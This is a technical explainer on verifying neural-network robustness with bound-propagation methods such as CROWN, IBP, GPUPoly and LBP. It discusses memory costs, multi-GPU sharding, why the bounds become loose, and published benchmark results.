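α,β-CROWN can also process the margins of the final pass in groups. One setting controls how many wrong classes α-CROWN handles at once, and according to MathWorks the default is 32. For VGG-16 with 1,000 classes, this shrinks the matrix linking the margins to the first layer from 12.8 gigabytes to 0.4. Another setting, off by default, removes margins before α-CROWN starts if plain CROWN has already proved them positive.

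Chunking saves less memory when the slopes are optimised, because a program that optimises the intermediate and final bounds together has to keep each chunk's coefficients to compute gradients. According to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, the library optimises only the last layer's bounds by default. It can then treat the intermediate bounds as fixed numbers, so it doesn't need to compute gradients through the wide hidden layers.

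### What GPUPoly achieved

In 2021, GPUPoly analysed ResNet34 in a median of 34.5 milliseconds per image. ResNet34 has more than five times as many neurons as the standard GPU code of the time could handle. On the networks that Müller and colleagues tested with both programs, GPUPoly was as precise as the CPU version of DeepPoly and much faster. For a convolutional network with 230,000 neurons, the median time fell from 309 seconds with DeepPoly to 4.54 milliseconds with GPUPoly.

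The images were small ones from CIFAR-10, and ResNet34 had been trained with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to verify. The perturbation limit was ε = 8/255. The network correctly classified only 356 of the first 1,000 test images, and GPUPoly proved 229 of those robust.

The speed depended heavily on the training method. Müller and colleagues tested two versions of an 18-layer residual network with 558,000 neurons. The version trained with DiffAI took a median of 16.9 milliseconds at ε = 8/255. The other version was trained with ordinary adversarial training, which fits the network to adversarial examples found by an attack. It took 397 seconds at ε = 1/500, more than 20,000 times as long for a perturbation limit about 16 times smaller.

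Both versions had the same number of neurons, and the difference comes mainly from stable-neuron skipping. Networks trained to be verifiable have relatively few unstable neurons, so GPUPoly could usually stop its backward passes early. On some images it couldn't, and these took orders of magnitude longer than the median. The 34.5-millisecond runtime therefore applies when there is little left to compute. For a network of similar size without such training, several minutes per image is a better estimate.

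### Dividing the work between GPUs

Fully connected networks have no zeros to skip, but using more than one GPU can help fit them in memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for doing this from large-model training and tested both on two GPUs.

The first is fully sharded data parallelism, which divides only the weights. Each GPU permanently stores half of every weight matrix. Just before the backward pass reaches a layer, the GPUs exchange halves so that each has the full matrix, and they discard the half they received once the layer is done. Each GPU does the same arithmetic as a single GPU would, and in all eight correctness tests the bounds were identical to the single-GPU bounds to the last bit.

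This is the technique that cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide, fully connected networks. For the widest, the peak per GPU went from 14.8 to 9.8 gigabytes. The saving stays well below half because every GPU still holds the full coefficient matrices. Vorobyov and Ilyushin model a network with d layers of h neurons each, P GPUs and C coefficient matrices in memory at once. A single GPU then needs about (d + C)h² numbers, and each of P GPUs needs about

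(d/P + 1 + C)h².

For four layers and two GPUs, with C between 1 and 4, this formula predicts a saving of only about 12 to 20 per cent. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest that the larger measured saving comes from overheads that sharding partly avoids, such as fragmented memory. Adding GPUs would reduce only the first term, so with four layers and two coefficient matrices, even an unlimited number of GPUs would save at most half the memory.

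Sharding saves much less memory on convolutional networks because their weights are small. On a medium-sized CIFAR-100 ResNet, it reduced peak memory from 960 to 930 megabytes. It saved nothing in branch and bound, where slopes fill most of the memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin traced an apparent 27-fold advantage for sharding in early runs to the single-GPU program, which was automatically enlarging its batches and so processing a different workload.

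The second technique, tensor parallelism, divides the coefficient matrices as well as the weights across GPUs. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it cut peak memory per GPU almost in half, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes.

In deeper networks, however, the bounds got worse. Computing exact intermediate bounds for neurons inside a divided part of the network would have required the GPUs to communicate at every step of every backward pass, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used IBP for these neurons instead. The table shows the largest change in a lower bound, compared with CROWN on one GPU, for MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer.

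| Network | Divided pairs of layers | Largest change in a lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 × 2 | 1 | under 0.0000001 |
| 256 × 4, built in PyTorch | 2 | 2.51 |
| 256 × 4, from VNN-COMP | 2 | 5.64 |
| 256 × 6, from VNN-COMP | 3 | 792 |

The bounds remained sound in every case, but a lower bound that drops by 792 is very unlikely to stay above zero. The substituted intervals caused the drop, since dividing a matrix multiplication changes its result only by rounding error. Vorobyov and Ilyushin think a version with more communication could recover most of the lost precision, but they judged the engineering effort unjustified because weight sharding already gave exact bounds. They name dividing the slopes between GPUs as the next step.

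### Slopes and waiting subproblems

Stable neurons also need no adjustable slopes. Luna creates slopes only for unstable neurons, when a backward pass first reaches them. α,β-CROWN has a "sparse α" option for this, on by default. If a program optimises the intermediate bounds too, the number of unstable neurons determines both how many sets of slopes it needs and how many slopes are in each set. If only 10 per cent of the neurons in each layer were unstable, the two layers of 65,536 neurons that would otherwise need 17 gigabytes of slopes would need about 0.17 gigabytes.

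An option in auto_LiRPA goes further by making all the neurons in a layer share one set of slopes when the program computes their bounds. For the same two layers, that leaves 65,536 slopes, or about 0.26 megabytes. The bounds are still sound but, according to auto_LiRPA's documentation, slightly looser, because one set of slopes can't be the best choice for every neuron.

Branch and bound allows a similar trade for queued subproblems. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes a verifier that uses zonotopes, which are sets formed by adding multiples of fixed vectors to a central point, with each multiplier between −1 and 1. Splitting a problem adds linear constraints to the zonotope. To save memory, the verifier stores only a lower and an upper bound per dimension for each queued subproblem. Computing these bounds exactly would require two linear programs per dimension, so the verifier uses a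 faster approximation that runs well on a GPU. The resulting box can contain points that the constrained zonotope excluded, so the verifier may need to split more later.

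## Why the bounds become loose

A verifier that fits in memory may still return bounds that are too wide to prove anything. Part of the width is real, because the network's output can vary more when more pixels may change. The linear relaxation adds the rest as error. A tighter verifier can reduce only this error, so after a failed proof it matters which of the two caused the failure.

### How far a neuron really moves

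A neuron in the first layer computes z = w·x + b. If each of its n inputs may change by up to ε, z can rise or fall by at most

ε‖w‖₁ = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

This bound is exact, because moving every brightness value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises z by the full amount.

ReLU networks usually start training from random weights with mean 0 and variance 2/n, which keeps pre-activations at about the same size whatever n is. If the weights follow a normal distribution, their average absolute value is 2/√(πn), so the n absolute values add up to about 1.13√n. In the worst case, every input change pushes z the same way, and z moves by about 1.13·ε·√n. At ε = 1/255, that is 0.25 for a fully connected layer on a 32-by-32 colour image, which has 3,072 inputs, and 1.7 on a 224-by-224 image, which has 150,528. Changes with random signs mostly cancel and typically move z by only ε√2,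 or 0.006, on either image.

These intervals are exact, so no verifier can narrow them. A wider interval is more likely to contain zero, which makes the neuron unstable. If the brightness values have a root mean square of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the layer has no biases, z has a standard deviation of 0.71 on both images. About 27 per cent of the neurons are then unstable on the small image, and about 98 per cent on the large one.

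Convolutions delay this effect. A 3-by-3 filter over three colour channels has 27 inputs at any image size, so by the same formula a first-layer neuron moves by up to 0.023 on both images. Deeper neurons depend on more of the image. In VGG-16, a neuron in conv3_3 depends on 4,800 brightness values and one in conv5_3 on about 115,000. The absolute values of a linear function's N coefficients add up to at most L√N, where L is the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector. The factor √N is 5 for the first layer, 69 for conv3_3 and 339 for conv5_3. The value for conv5_3 is close to the 388 of a fully connected layer on the same image.

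### What one unstable neuron adds

The relaxation adds error only at unstable neurons. The upper line of such a neuron is u(z − l)/(u − l). At z = 0 the ReLU's output is 0, so the gap between the line and the ReLU is

−ul/(u − l).

The gap between the ReLU and its upper line is widest at z = 0. To the left, the ReLU stays at 0 and the line falls to meet it at z = l. To the right, the gap is −l(u − z)/(u − l), which shrinks to zero at z = u. An interval from −1 to 1 has a gap of 0.5 at z = 0, while an interval from −0.1 to 1 has a gap of only 0.09, so a neuron that is barely unstable adds little looseness.

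Let z₀ be the neuron's value at the original image, and let its interval extend r on either side. When r exceeds |z₀|, the gap at zero is (r² − z₀²)/2r, which approaches r/2 as r grows. At the original image, the line is (r − |z₀|)/2 too high. Raising ε makes more neurons unstable and widens the gap for those already unstable. In the fully connected layer above, the average excess at the original image, counting stable neurons as zero, is 0.017 for the small image and 0.58 for the large one. The average excess is therefore 34 times as large for the large image, whose intervals are 7 times as wide.

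The lower line αz also adds an error, which is (1 − α)z when z is positive and α|z| when z is negative.

### How the errors build up

When CROWN computes an upper bound, each unstable neuron with a positive coefficient A adds the constant A·(−ul/(u − l)). A neuron with a negative coefficient uses the lower line, which has no constant. Because these constants are never negative, they can't cancel the way linear terms can. In the two-neuron network from the first section, x₂ cancelled in the upper bound, but the two constants of 1 added to 2.

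The constants widen the bounds of the next layer, which makes more of its neurons unstable. In the two-neuron network, CROWN's upper bound on y is 3 instead of 2, so CROWN would treat a further neuron z₃ = y − 2.5 as unstable although it is always inactive. It would then bound the neuron's output by 0.5 instead of 0, and the weights of later layers would multiply that error.

The table shows how fast this process runs, calculated for an untrained network with random weights and fully connected hidden layers of 4,096 neurons. The other conditions are the same as above. Each figure is the distance between a neuron's value at the original image and its upper bound. From the second layer on, the figures include only the excess of the upper lines in the layer just before, so CROWN's actual bounds are wider, whatever lower slopes it uses.

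| Layer | 32 × 32 image | 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 2 | at least 0.6 | at least 21 |
| 3 | at least 3.5 | at least 370 |
| 4 | at least 54 | at least 6,600 |

If no ReLU switched on or off, a neuron's value in any of these layers could change by only about 0.25 on the small image and 1.7 on the large one. Once the intervals are much wider than the pre-activations, nearly every neuron is unstable with a gap of about r/2. Positive weights from n neurons add up to about 0.56√n, so each further layer multiplies the width by at least 0.28√n, or 18 for 4,096 neurons. The small image reaches this point about a layer and a half later than the large one. Trained weights are not random, so the numbers for a real network will differ, but the same feedback occurs.

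Shen, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *BAB-ND*, which uses CROWN to plan robot movements. Their planner predicts the result of a long series of actions by applying a learned model of the scene repeatedly, up to 20 times in some tests. Each application adds layers, and the bounds became too loose to rule out bad plans. Shen and colleagues stopped the backward pass early and replaced the intermediate bounds with the smallest and largest values found by sampling. Sampling can miss extreme values, so the resulting bounds are no longer sound, which is acceptable for planning but not for verification.

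### Combinations that no image produces

Intermediate bounds describe each neuron separately. Together they form a box containing every combination of values that keeps each neuron between its own l and u. The set of combinations the network can produce is usually much smaller, because all the neurons depend on the same pixels.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes geometric loss, which comes from replacing the true set with a larger one, from functional loss, which arises when the linear bound is worse than it needs to be on the chosen set. For a single layer of ReLUs, α-CROWN has no functional loss. With the right slopes, the minimum of its linear bound over the box equals the true minimum over the box, so all its error in that layer comes from using the box in place of the true set.

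In the two-neuron network, the upper bound (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 is exact at the corner z₁ = z₂ = 2, where it and the true output both equal 4. No permitted input reaches that corner, because that would require x₁ = 2. The linear bound must still be valid there, which makes it higher than necessary for the inputs that are permitted.

In a deep network, the backward pass replaces the ReLU at every unstable neuron with either its upper or lower line, whichever is worse for the claim being verified. An upper line touches the ReLU only at l and u, the ends of the neuron's input interval, so the bound can be exact only if a single image puts every neuron with an upper line at l or u. Such an image almost never exists when thousands of neurons are unstable.

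A dependence can also be lost before the first layer, in how the inputs are encoded. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) verifies decoders that reconstruct images from radio signals. An error in the receiver's phase estimate rotates all the received symbols by the same angle, but giving each symbol its own interval allows them to rotate by different angles. With this encoding, the bound on a small decoder's average pixel error rose from 0.32 to 0.52 as the permitted phase error went from 0 to 10 degrees. When the shared rotation was an input and an extra linear layer computed the symbols from it, the bound rose only to 0.33.

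### Why plain intervals grow faster

IBP discards the dependence between neurons at every layer, so it shows the same problem in its most severe form. If the inputs to an affine layer have interval widths d, the widths of its outputs are |W|d, where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. For affine layers in a row, the widths are

|Wₖ| ··· |W₂| |W₁| d,

whereas the true widths are |Wₖ···W₂W₁|d. In the true product, positive and negative terms can cancel before the absolute value makes them all positive. IBP takes absolute values first, so nothing cancels.

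The layer that maps (x₁, x₂) to ((x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₁ − x₂)/√2) reflects the plane without stretching it, so applying it twice returns the original point. If both inputs start in [−1, 1], IBP multiplies the interval widths by √2 at each layer. After 20 such layers, it gives [−1024, 1024], although the true range is still [−1, 1]. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) calls this the wrapping effect and proves that the effect makes IBP's bounds grow exponentially with depth in networks of orthogonal layers, which preserve all distances.

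Measurements on untrained networks agree with this. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) found that the intervals of a simple convolutional network explode under the usual random weights, growing by the largest factors in the larger layers. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) found that the tightness of IBP's bounds in a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 fell exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width, both with ReLUs and in purely linear networks.

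CROWN has no wrapping effect in affine layers. It multiplies the signed matrices and takes absolute values only when it reaches the pixels, so it is exact on any network whose neurons are all stable. Its advantage over IBP shrinks as more neurons become unstable. In the random network above, IBP's intervals eventually grow by a factor of 36 per layer, compared with at least 18 for CROWN. The wrapping effect also returns if a program takes its intermediate bounds from IBP, which is why the bounds in Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tensor-parallel experiments got so much worse with depth.

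### Why ℓ2 balls are harder

The smallest box around an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ extends ρ from the centre along each axis. In n dimensions, its corners are ρ√n from the centre, so replacing the ball with the box multiplies the largest distance from the centre by √n. More generally, for an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates, Chiu and colleagues give this factor as the Euclidean length of the vector of semi-axes divided by the longest semi-axis. The factor is √n for a ball and close to 1 for a long, thin ellipsoid.

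CROWN's closed form handles an ℓ2 ball exactly at the pixels, but its ReLU lines still come from a box. Suppose a layer has n neurons, each equal to one input, and the output is the sum of their ReLUs. The inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 around zero. The largest possible output is √n, which occurs when all inputs equal 1/√n. Each neuron's interval is correctly [−1, 1], so each upper line is z/2 + 1/2, and CROWN's upper bound is

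√n/2 + n/2.

For 100 inputs, the true maximum is 10 and CROWN's upper bound is 55. For 3,072 inputs, the true maximum is 55 and CROWN's upper bound is 1,564. If the perturbation set is instead the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, which is a box, the true maximum is n, the number of inputs, and CROWN finds it exactly.

### What measurements on trained networks show

In 2021, Lyu and colleagues found that an average of more than 95 per cent of the neurons in a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier were unstable at ε = 2/255, measured over 100 test images. The classifier had five convolutional layers and one hidden fully connected layer, and practically every neuron in the later layers was unstable (*Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*).

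Lyu and colleagues used IBP for the count, so 95 per cent overstates how many neurons can really switch. Linear bounds would have found more of them stable. On the same kind of network, two relatives of CROWN that need less computation gave output ranges 10 to 1,000 times narrower than IBP's over a wide range of ε. The count still applies to a program that relies on IBP to decide which neurons to skip, since it could skip fewer than 5 per cent of them. In networks trained to have tight IBP bounds, by contrast, most neurons are inactive.

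More recent results show that the bounds loosen as the perturbation grows. Chiu and colleagues computed average lower bounds on the margins of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers for a range of ℓ2 radii. At small radii, α-CROWN's bounds were close to those of tighter methods, but they fell much faster as the radius increased. Chiu and colleagues attribute the general decline of such methods at larger radii to the rapidly growing number of unstable neurons and to looser relaxations.

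Le and colleagues provide some evidence on input size, using DeepPoly to bound the average pixel error of three normally trained decoders. Raising the signal-to-noise ratio from 10 to 30 decibels makes the permitted noise on each input ten times smaller.

| Decoder | Received symbols | Layers | Parameters | Error bound at 10 dB | Error bound at 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 32 | 4 | 7,700 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
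| Medium | 192 | 4 | 29,100 | above 1 | 0.19 |
| Large | 256 | 5 | 143,400 | above 1 | above 1 |

Le and colleagues attribute the failure on the large decoder to its number of inputs. However, that decoder also has one more layer than the medium one and almost five times as many parameters, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of input size. The small and medium decoders are a better comparison because they have the same depth, although their parameter counts also differ. Fine-tuning the large decoder to be less sensitive to its inputs lowered its bound at 30 decibels to 0.08 without changing the number of inputs.

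### Attention, max pooling and smooth functions

Other nonlinear operations also add errors. Max pooling over two values can be written as max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Its relaxation is exact if one value is always larger, and otherwise has the same gap as a ReLU whose pre-activation is a − b. Neighbouring values in an image tend to rise and fall together, so bounding a − b by subtracting two separate intervals makes the gap larger than necessary.

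Smooth functions such as the sigmoid are nearly straight over short intervals, so the error of a linear bound shrinks with the square of the interval's width. Over long intervals, a sloped line fits the S-shaped curve badly and can rise above 1, although the sigmoid never does.

Attention, the central operation of transformers, multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. A standard linear lower bound for a product is

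xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y,

where l_x and l_y are the lower bounds on x and y. The error is (x − l_x)(y − l_y), which can be as large as the product of the two interval widths. Doubling both widths therefore quadruples the largest error, whereas it only doubles the gap of a ReLU. Attention also applies the softmax function, which contains exponentials and a division and so needs further relaxations. Le and colleagues left transformer-based decoders to future work because their relaxations don't cover attention.

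### Loose bounds or a fragile network?

A bound is vacuous if it is sound but too wide to establish anything useful. For example, if brightness runs from 0 to 1, the average pixel error can't exceed 1, so the verifier's bound of 1.23 on the small decoder adds no information.

A negative lower bound on a margin is harder to interpret, because the network may be vulnerable or the bound may just be loose. An attack helps to distinguish these cases, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image by a small step in the direction that lowers the margin fastest and moves it back into the perturbation set if it leaves. The lowest margin that PGD finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, and the verifier's result is a lower bound. If PGD finds a negative margin, the network is not robust, so no sound verifier can prove that it is. If PGD's margin is positive and the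 verifier's bound is negative, either the bound is loose or the attack missed an adversarial example. A better verifier could raise the lower bound by at most the difference between the two values.

Across a test set, the share of images on which the network is truly robust lies between verified accuracy and accuracy under attack. If the two are far apart, running a tighter verifier on the same network can show whether the first verifier's loose bounds caused the gap. Chiu and colleagues made this comparison for ℓ2 perturbations. Their own verifier was the tightest in their tests. It approximates the set of reachable pre-activations more closely than a box does and also splits the problem into cases.

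| Network | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy under PGD | Verified by α-CROWN | Verified by the tightest method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84% | 0% | 82.5% |
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV | 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 24/255 | 50% | 22.5% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% | 49% |

On the second network, α-CROWN verified none of the images, although at least 96.5 per cent were robust, so its failure was due almost entirely to loose bounds. On the last network, 14.5 per cent of the images remain undecided. The attack may have missed adversarial examples, or both verifiers may have failed to verify robust images. On ConvLarge, a very simple method verified 77 per cent of the images in about a second each, far more than α-CROWN did. It multiplies together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance, and training had kept those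 factors small. The same method verified nothing on CNN-small ADV and CNN-A-Adv, the two networks in the table without such training.

Ordinary test data can replace an attack, but it gives weaker evidence. Le and colleagues sent ten images over a real radio link 30 times each, and the largest reconstruction errors were between 38 and 65 per cent of the certified bounds. Radio noise isn't chosen to maximise the error, so the true maximum may be higher, and the bounds are probably less than 2.6 times that maximum.

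Sampling can also show where in the network the bounds become loose. A user can run the network on many images from the perturbation set, preferably including some found by attacks, and record the smallest and largest pre-activation of each neuron. The sampled ranges always lie inside the true ones. If CROWN's intervals are close to these ranges in the early layers but hundreds of times wider a few layers later, relaxation error is the likely cause, and the most promising fix is to tighten the bounds for the layers in between.

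## Mixing interval and linear bounds

CROWN spends most of its time and memory computing intermediate bounds, and its final result is sound as long as those bounds are sound. Several verifiers therefore use a method that needs less time and memory for the hidden layers and accept wider intervals. The wider intervals may lose a verifier almost none of its proofs or all of them, depending on how the network was trained and the slopes used in the linear bounds.

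### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues proposed CROWN-IBP in 2019, mainly for training, but it also works as a verifier. IBP first runs forward through the whole network to compute lower and upper bounds, l and u, for every hidden neuron. CROWN then uses these intervals to set the lines that bound each activation, and makes a single backward pass from the margins to the pixels.

The backward pass carries one row per margin, so a ten-class problem takes the equivalent of about 11 runs of the network, including IBP, while CROWN needs one run per neuron. Memory use falls just as sharply because no coefficient matrix has more than nine rows. Because the pass starts at the small last layer, a program can also move the rows back through each convolution with a standard transposed convolution, without unfolding the filters into a full matrix.

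### Forward propagation

Linear bound propagation (LBP), which Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2021, runs forward like IBP but carries linear functions of the pixels instead of numbers. auto_LiRPA has a similar forward mode. Suppose that a layer's pre-activations z satisfy

Lx + r ≤ z ≤ Ux + s

for every image x in the perturbation set. CROWN's closed form turns these functions into numerical bounds l and u, which determine the lines for the layer's ReLUs. Let D and E be the diagonal matrices of the lower and upper slopes, and let t hold the constants of the upper lines. If the next layer has weights W and biases b, its pre-activations have the lower bound L′x + r′, where

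L′ = W⁺DL + W⁻EU  and  r′ = W⁺Dr + W⁻(Es + t) + b.

As in IBP, W⁺ and W⁻ are the positive and negative parts of W. In the lower bound, a positive weight multiplies the lower function of its input, and a negative weight multiplies the upper one. The upper bound swaps the two functions.

LBP needs one such step per layer, so its running time grows linearly with depth, while CROWN's grows quadratically. Its largest matrix has one row per neuron and one column for every input that may vary. On a fully perturbed 224-by-224 image, a 64-channel layer with 3.2 million neurons needs 1.9 terabytes for one dense matrix, and LBP needs two, one for each bound. With block storage, the largest matrix in VGG-16's convolutional layers would be conv5_3's, at 46 gigabytes, but the pair would still not fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU. Processing the rows in chunks is also harder than in CROWN, because LBP needs each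 chunk's coefficients again to compute the next layer.

Forward propagation is worthwhile when few inputs vary. If an attacker may change only a 5-by-5 patch of a colour photograph, the matrix has 75 columns and takes just under 1 gigabyte for the layer of 3.2 million neurons. If a single number controls the perturbation, such as a change in overall brightness, the matrix is one column of 13 megabytes. In the 2025 VNN-COMP benchmarks that LeCates and Wu used, the number of varying inputs ranges from 2 in some control networks to 5,376 in one set of convolutional networks.

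LBP is looser than a full backward pass because it bounds each neuron before later layers combine it with others. Take z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ from the two-neuron network, with lower slopes of 0, and add a second layer:

p = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂),  q = ReLU(z₁),  f = ReLU(p) − ReLU(q).

Neither p nor q can be negative, so the second pair of ReLUs changes nothing and f equals ReLU(z₂), whose range is [0, 2]. CROWN finds this range exactly because ReLU(z₁) cancels in the backward pass before a line replaces it. LBP replaces ReLU(z₁) before it can cancel, so the bounds p ≤ x₁ + 2 and q ≥ 0 give only f ≤ 3, and LBP's lower bound on f is −2.

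### Stopping the backward pass early

Relaxed-CROWN-v, also from Lyu and colleagues, lies between LBP and CROWN. To bound layer k, it goes back v layers, then substitutes the linear bounds it has already stored for layer k − v as functions of the pixels. If k is no larger than v, it goes all the way back to the pixels. LBP is the case v = 1.

CROWN computes k matrices for layer k, and the relaxed version computes at most v + 1. For a 34-layer network and v = 3, the total falls from 595 matrices to 130. With dense storage, peak memory may not fall, because for v ≥ 2 the program still builds a full matrix between two hidden layers.

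With block storage, stopping early avoids the steps where the blocks are largest. Suppose a pass from VGG-16's conv3_3 stops two layers back, at conv3_1. By the same arithmetic, its coefficients take 21 gigabytes there and 15 gigabytes at the pixels, and the program never stores the 297 gigabytes that a full pass needs at conv1_1. But it must keep the stored functions for conv3_1, which take 5.5 gigabytes for each of the two bounds.

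### Which method is tighter

CROWN-LBP bounds the hidden layers with LBP, then runs one full backward pass from the margins, which adds little time. On a small, normally trained digit classifier, Lyu and colleagues measured 0.027 seconds per image for LBP and 0.032 for CROWN-LBP, compared with 0.011 for CROWN-IBP and 0.25 for CROWN.

They also proved how the bounds from these methods compare. For every output of the network, the lower bounds satisfy

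IBP ≤ LBP ≤ CROWN-LBP ≤ CROWN  and  IBP ≤ CROWN-IBP ≤ CROWN-LBP,

and the upper bounds satisfy the same inequalities in reverse. The theorem requires every method except IBP to use what Lyu and colleagues call the tight strategy, which gives each unstable ReLU a lower slope of 0 and the usual upper line.

Either LBP or CROWN-IBP can be tighter, and the theorem doesn't rank them. In the example with p and q, CROWN-IBP gives the exact range [0, 2], while LBP gives [−2, 3]. LBP is tighter for the neuron z₃ = y − 3.5 from the first section. It shows that the neuron is always inactive, while CROWN-IBP can only bound its output by 3/8.

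The condition on the slopes matters because, without it, better intermediate bounds can lead to a worse final result. With a lower slope of 0, narrowing a neuron's interval never makes either line worse. With the adaptive rule, it can. For example, shrinking the interval from [−2, 1.9] to [−1.8, 1.9] switches the lower slope from 0 to 1, and the new lower line is worse for every negative z.

### When linear bounds are looser than intervals

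The slopes have the largest effect on networks trained to have tight IBP bounds. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues verified four-layer networks of this kind using three methods. The table gives the verified error, so lower is better.

| Dataset and ε | IBP | CROWN | Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% | 45.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
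| MNIST, 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% | 99.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

On MNIST at ε = 0.4, IBP proved more than 83 per cent of the images robust, while CROWN proved almost none despite using far more computation. CROWN computed its own intermediate bounds, so taking them from a faster method can't explain the gap.

In 2021, Lyu and colleagues traced the problem to the lower slopes. They took a larger CIFAR-10 network, trained with IBP at ε = 8.8/255, and verified it at ε = 8/255 with each slope rule. The network was too large for CROWN to run on their GPU, so they compared the methods that need less memory.

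| Method | Mean lower bound on the margins, adaptive rule | Verified error | Mean lower bound on the margins, slopes of 0 | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (has no slopes to choose) | 2.125 | 70.10% | 2.125 | 70.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | −12.0 | 85.66% | 2.152 | 70.01% |
| LBP | −245,860 | 100% | 2.128 | 70.05% |
| CROWN-LBP | −151,630 | 99.99% | 2.152 | 69.98% |

The mean bound can be positive while 70 per cent of the images fail, because one negative bound among an image's nine margins prevents a proof.

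The same failure occurs in the two-neuron network. The adaptive rule chooses slopes of 1, which give y a lower bound of −2, while IBP and slopes of 0 both give a lower bound of 0.

IBP training makes this worse because it adjusts the weights to give good bounds with horizontal lines. It does not limit how far the bounds can fall when a verifier uses sloped lower lines instead. CROWN-IBP uses sloped lines only in its last pass, since its hidden intervals come from IBP. LBP uses them in every layer, so each layer's error widens the next layer's intervals and makes more neurons unstable, which probably explains why its bound is so much lower. Fast-Lin's slope, u/(u − l), is above 0 for every unstable neuron, whereas the adaptive rule sets the slope to 0 when |l| exceeds u. That may be why Fast-Lin did worse than CROWN in the 2019 tests.

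Choosing the right slopes removed the damage, but the best verified error was 69.98 per cent, only 0.12 points lower than with IBP. Most neurons in the network were inactive, and all the methods treat inactive neurons identically. The gain was larger on a network with leaky ReLUs, which output 0.01z for negative z. CROWN-LBP reduced that network's verified error from 52.02 to 47.26 per cent at ε = 2/255. At ε = 8/255, a second leaky ReLU network improved only from 69.05 to 68.45 per cent.

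The adaptive rule is usually tighter than slopes of 0 on normally trained networks, so slopes of 0 are not a good default everywhere. It is safer to compute both interval and linear bounds and keep the tighter lower and upper bounds for each neuron. The result is sound because both kinds of bound are valid. In the two-neuron network, IBP's [0, 4] and CROWN's [−2, 3] combine to [0, 3].

DeepPoly does something similar within the backward pass. According to Müller and colleagues, it computes a numerical bound at every layer it reaches, using that layer's known intervals, and keeps the tightest. The first of these bounds amounts to one step of IBP from the previous layer, so a program that also bounds every ReLU output by max(0, l) and max(0, u) can never produce a looser result than IBP.

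### What interval intermediate bounds cost

On networks without special training, the IBP intervals inside CROWN-IBP are the larger problem. Müller and colleagues compared CROWN-IBP with GPUPoly in 2021. GPUPoly makes backward passes from the hidden layers as well as the output, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of the intermediate bounds. The table shows how many images each program proved robust.

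| Network | Training | ε | Correctly classified | CROWN-IBP | GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvSuper | Normal | 8/255 | 9,901 | 0 | 8,885 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 500 | Normal | 1/500 | 5,607 | 0 | 4,519 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | DiffAI | 8/255 | 4,615 | 1,672 | 2,838 |
| MNIST, IBP_large_0.4 | CROWN-IBP | 0.3 | 9,820 | 9,332 | 9,338 |
| CIFAR-10, IBP_large_2_255 | CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 7,082 | 5,450 | 5,588 |
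| CIFAR-10, IBP_large_8_255 | CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 4,540 | 3,289 | 3,298 |
| MNIST, IBP_large_0.2 | CROWN-IBP | 0.258 | 9,895 | 4,071 | 7,122 |

On ConvSuper, CROWN-IBP took 0.3 milliseconds per image and GPUPoly took 266, but CROWN-IBP verified no images. It also verified none on an 18-layer residual network with ordinary adversarial training, where GPUPoly verified 648 of 823. On networks trained with CROWN-IBP, it verified nearly as many images as GPUPoly in three of four cases, the exception being the last network in the table. If that network was trained only on perturbations up to 0.2, as its name suggests, the test at 0.258 went beyond the range in which training had kept the intervals tight.

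Memory was also a reason to use IBP's intervals in 2021, because the GPU version of full CROWN ran out of it on most of these networks. That reason has weakened for small images. In LeCates and Wu's 2026 tests on 80-gigabyte GPUs, Luna and auto_LiRPA both completed every problem in 11 benchmark sets, including CIFAR-100 classifiers with up to 3.8 million parameters. Luna repeated its backward passes from the hidden layers in each of 20 rounds of slope optimisation. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tensor-parallel experiments showed in the same year that using IBP's intervals still reduces precision.

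### Intervals first, linear bounds where needed

By default, Luna combines the two methods without losing precision, because it keeps IBP's intervals only for neurons that those intervals prove stable and runs backward passes for the rest. Luna also offers CROWN-IBP, which skips the backward passes from the hidden layers. LeCates and Wu describe this option as requiring less computation but being less precise. Their published comparisons are between α-CROWN programs, so those results don't update the 2021 counts.

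Luna's saving depends on how many neurons IBP can prove stable, which can be very few on a normally trained network. GPUPoly can skip more neurons because it reruns IBP after tightening each layer.

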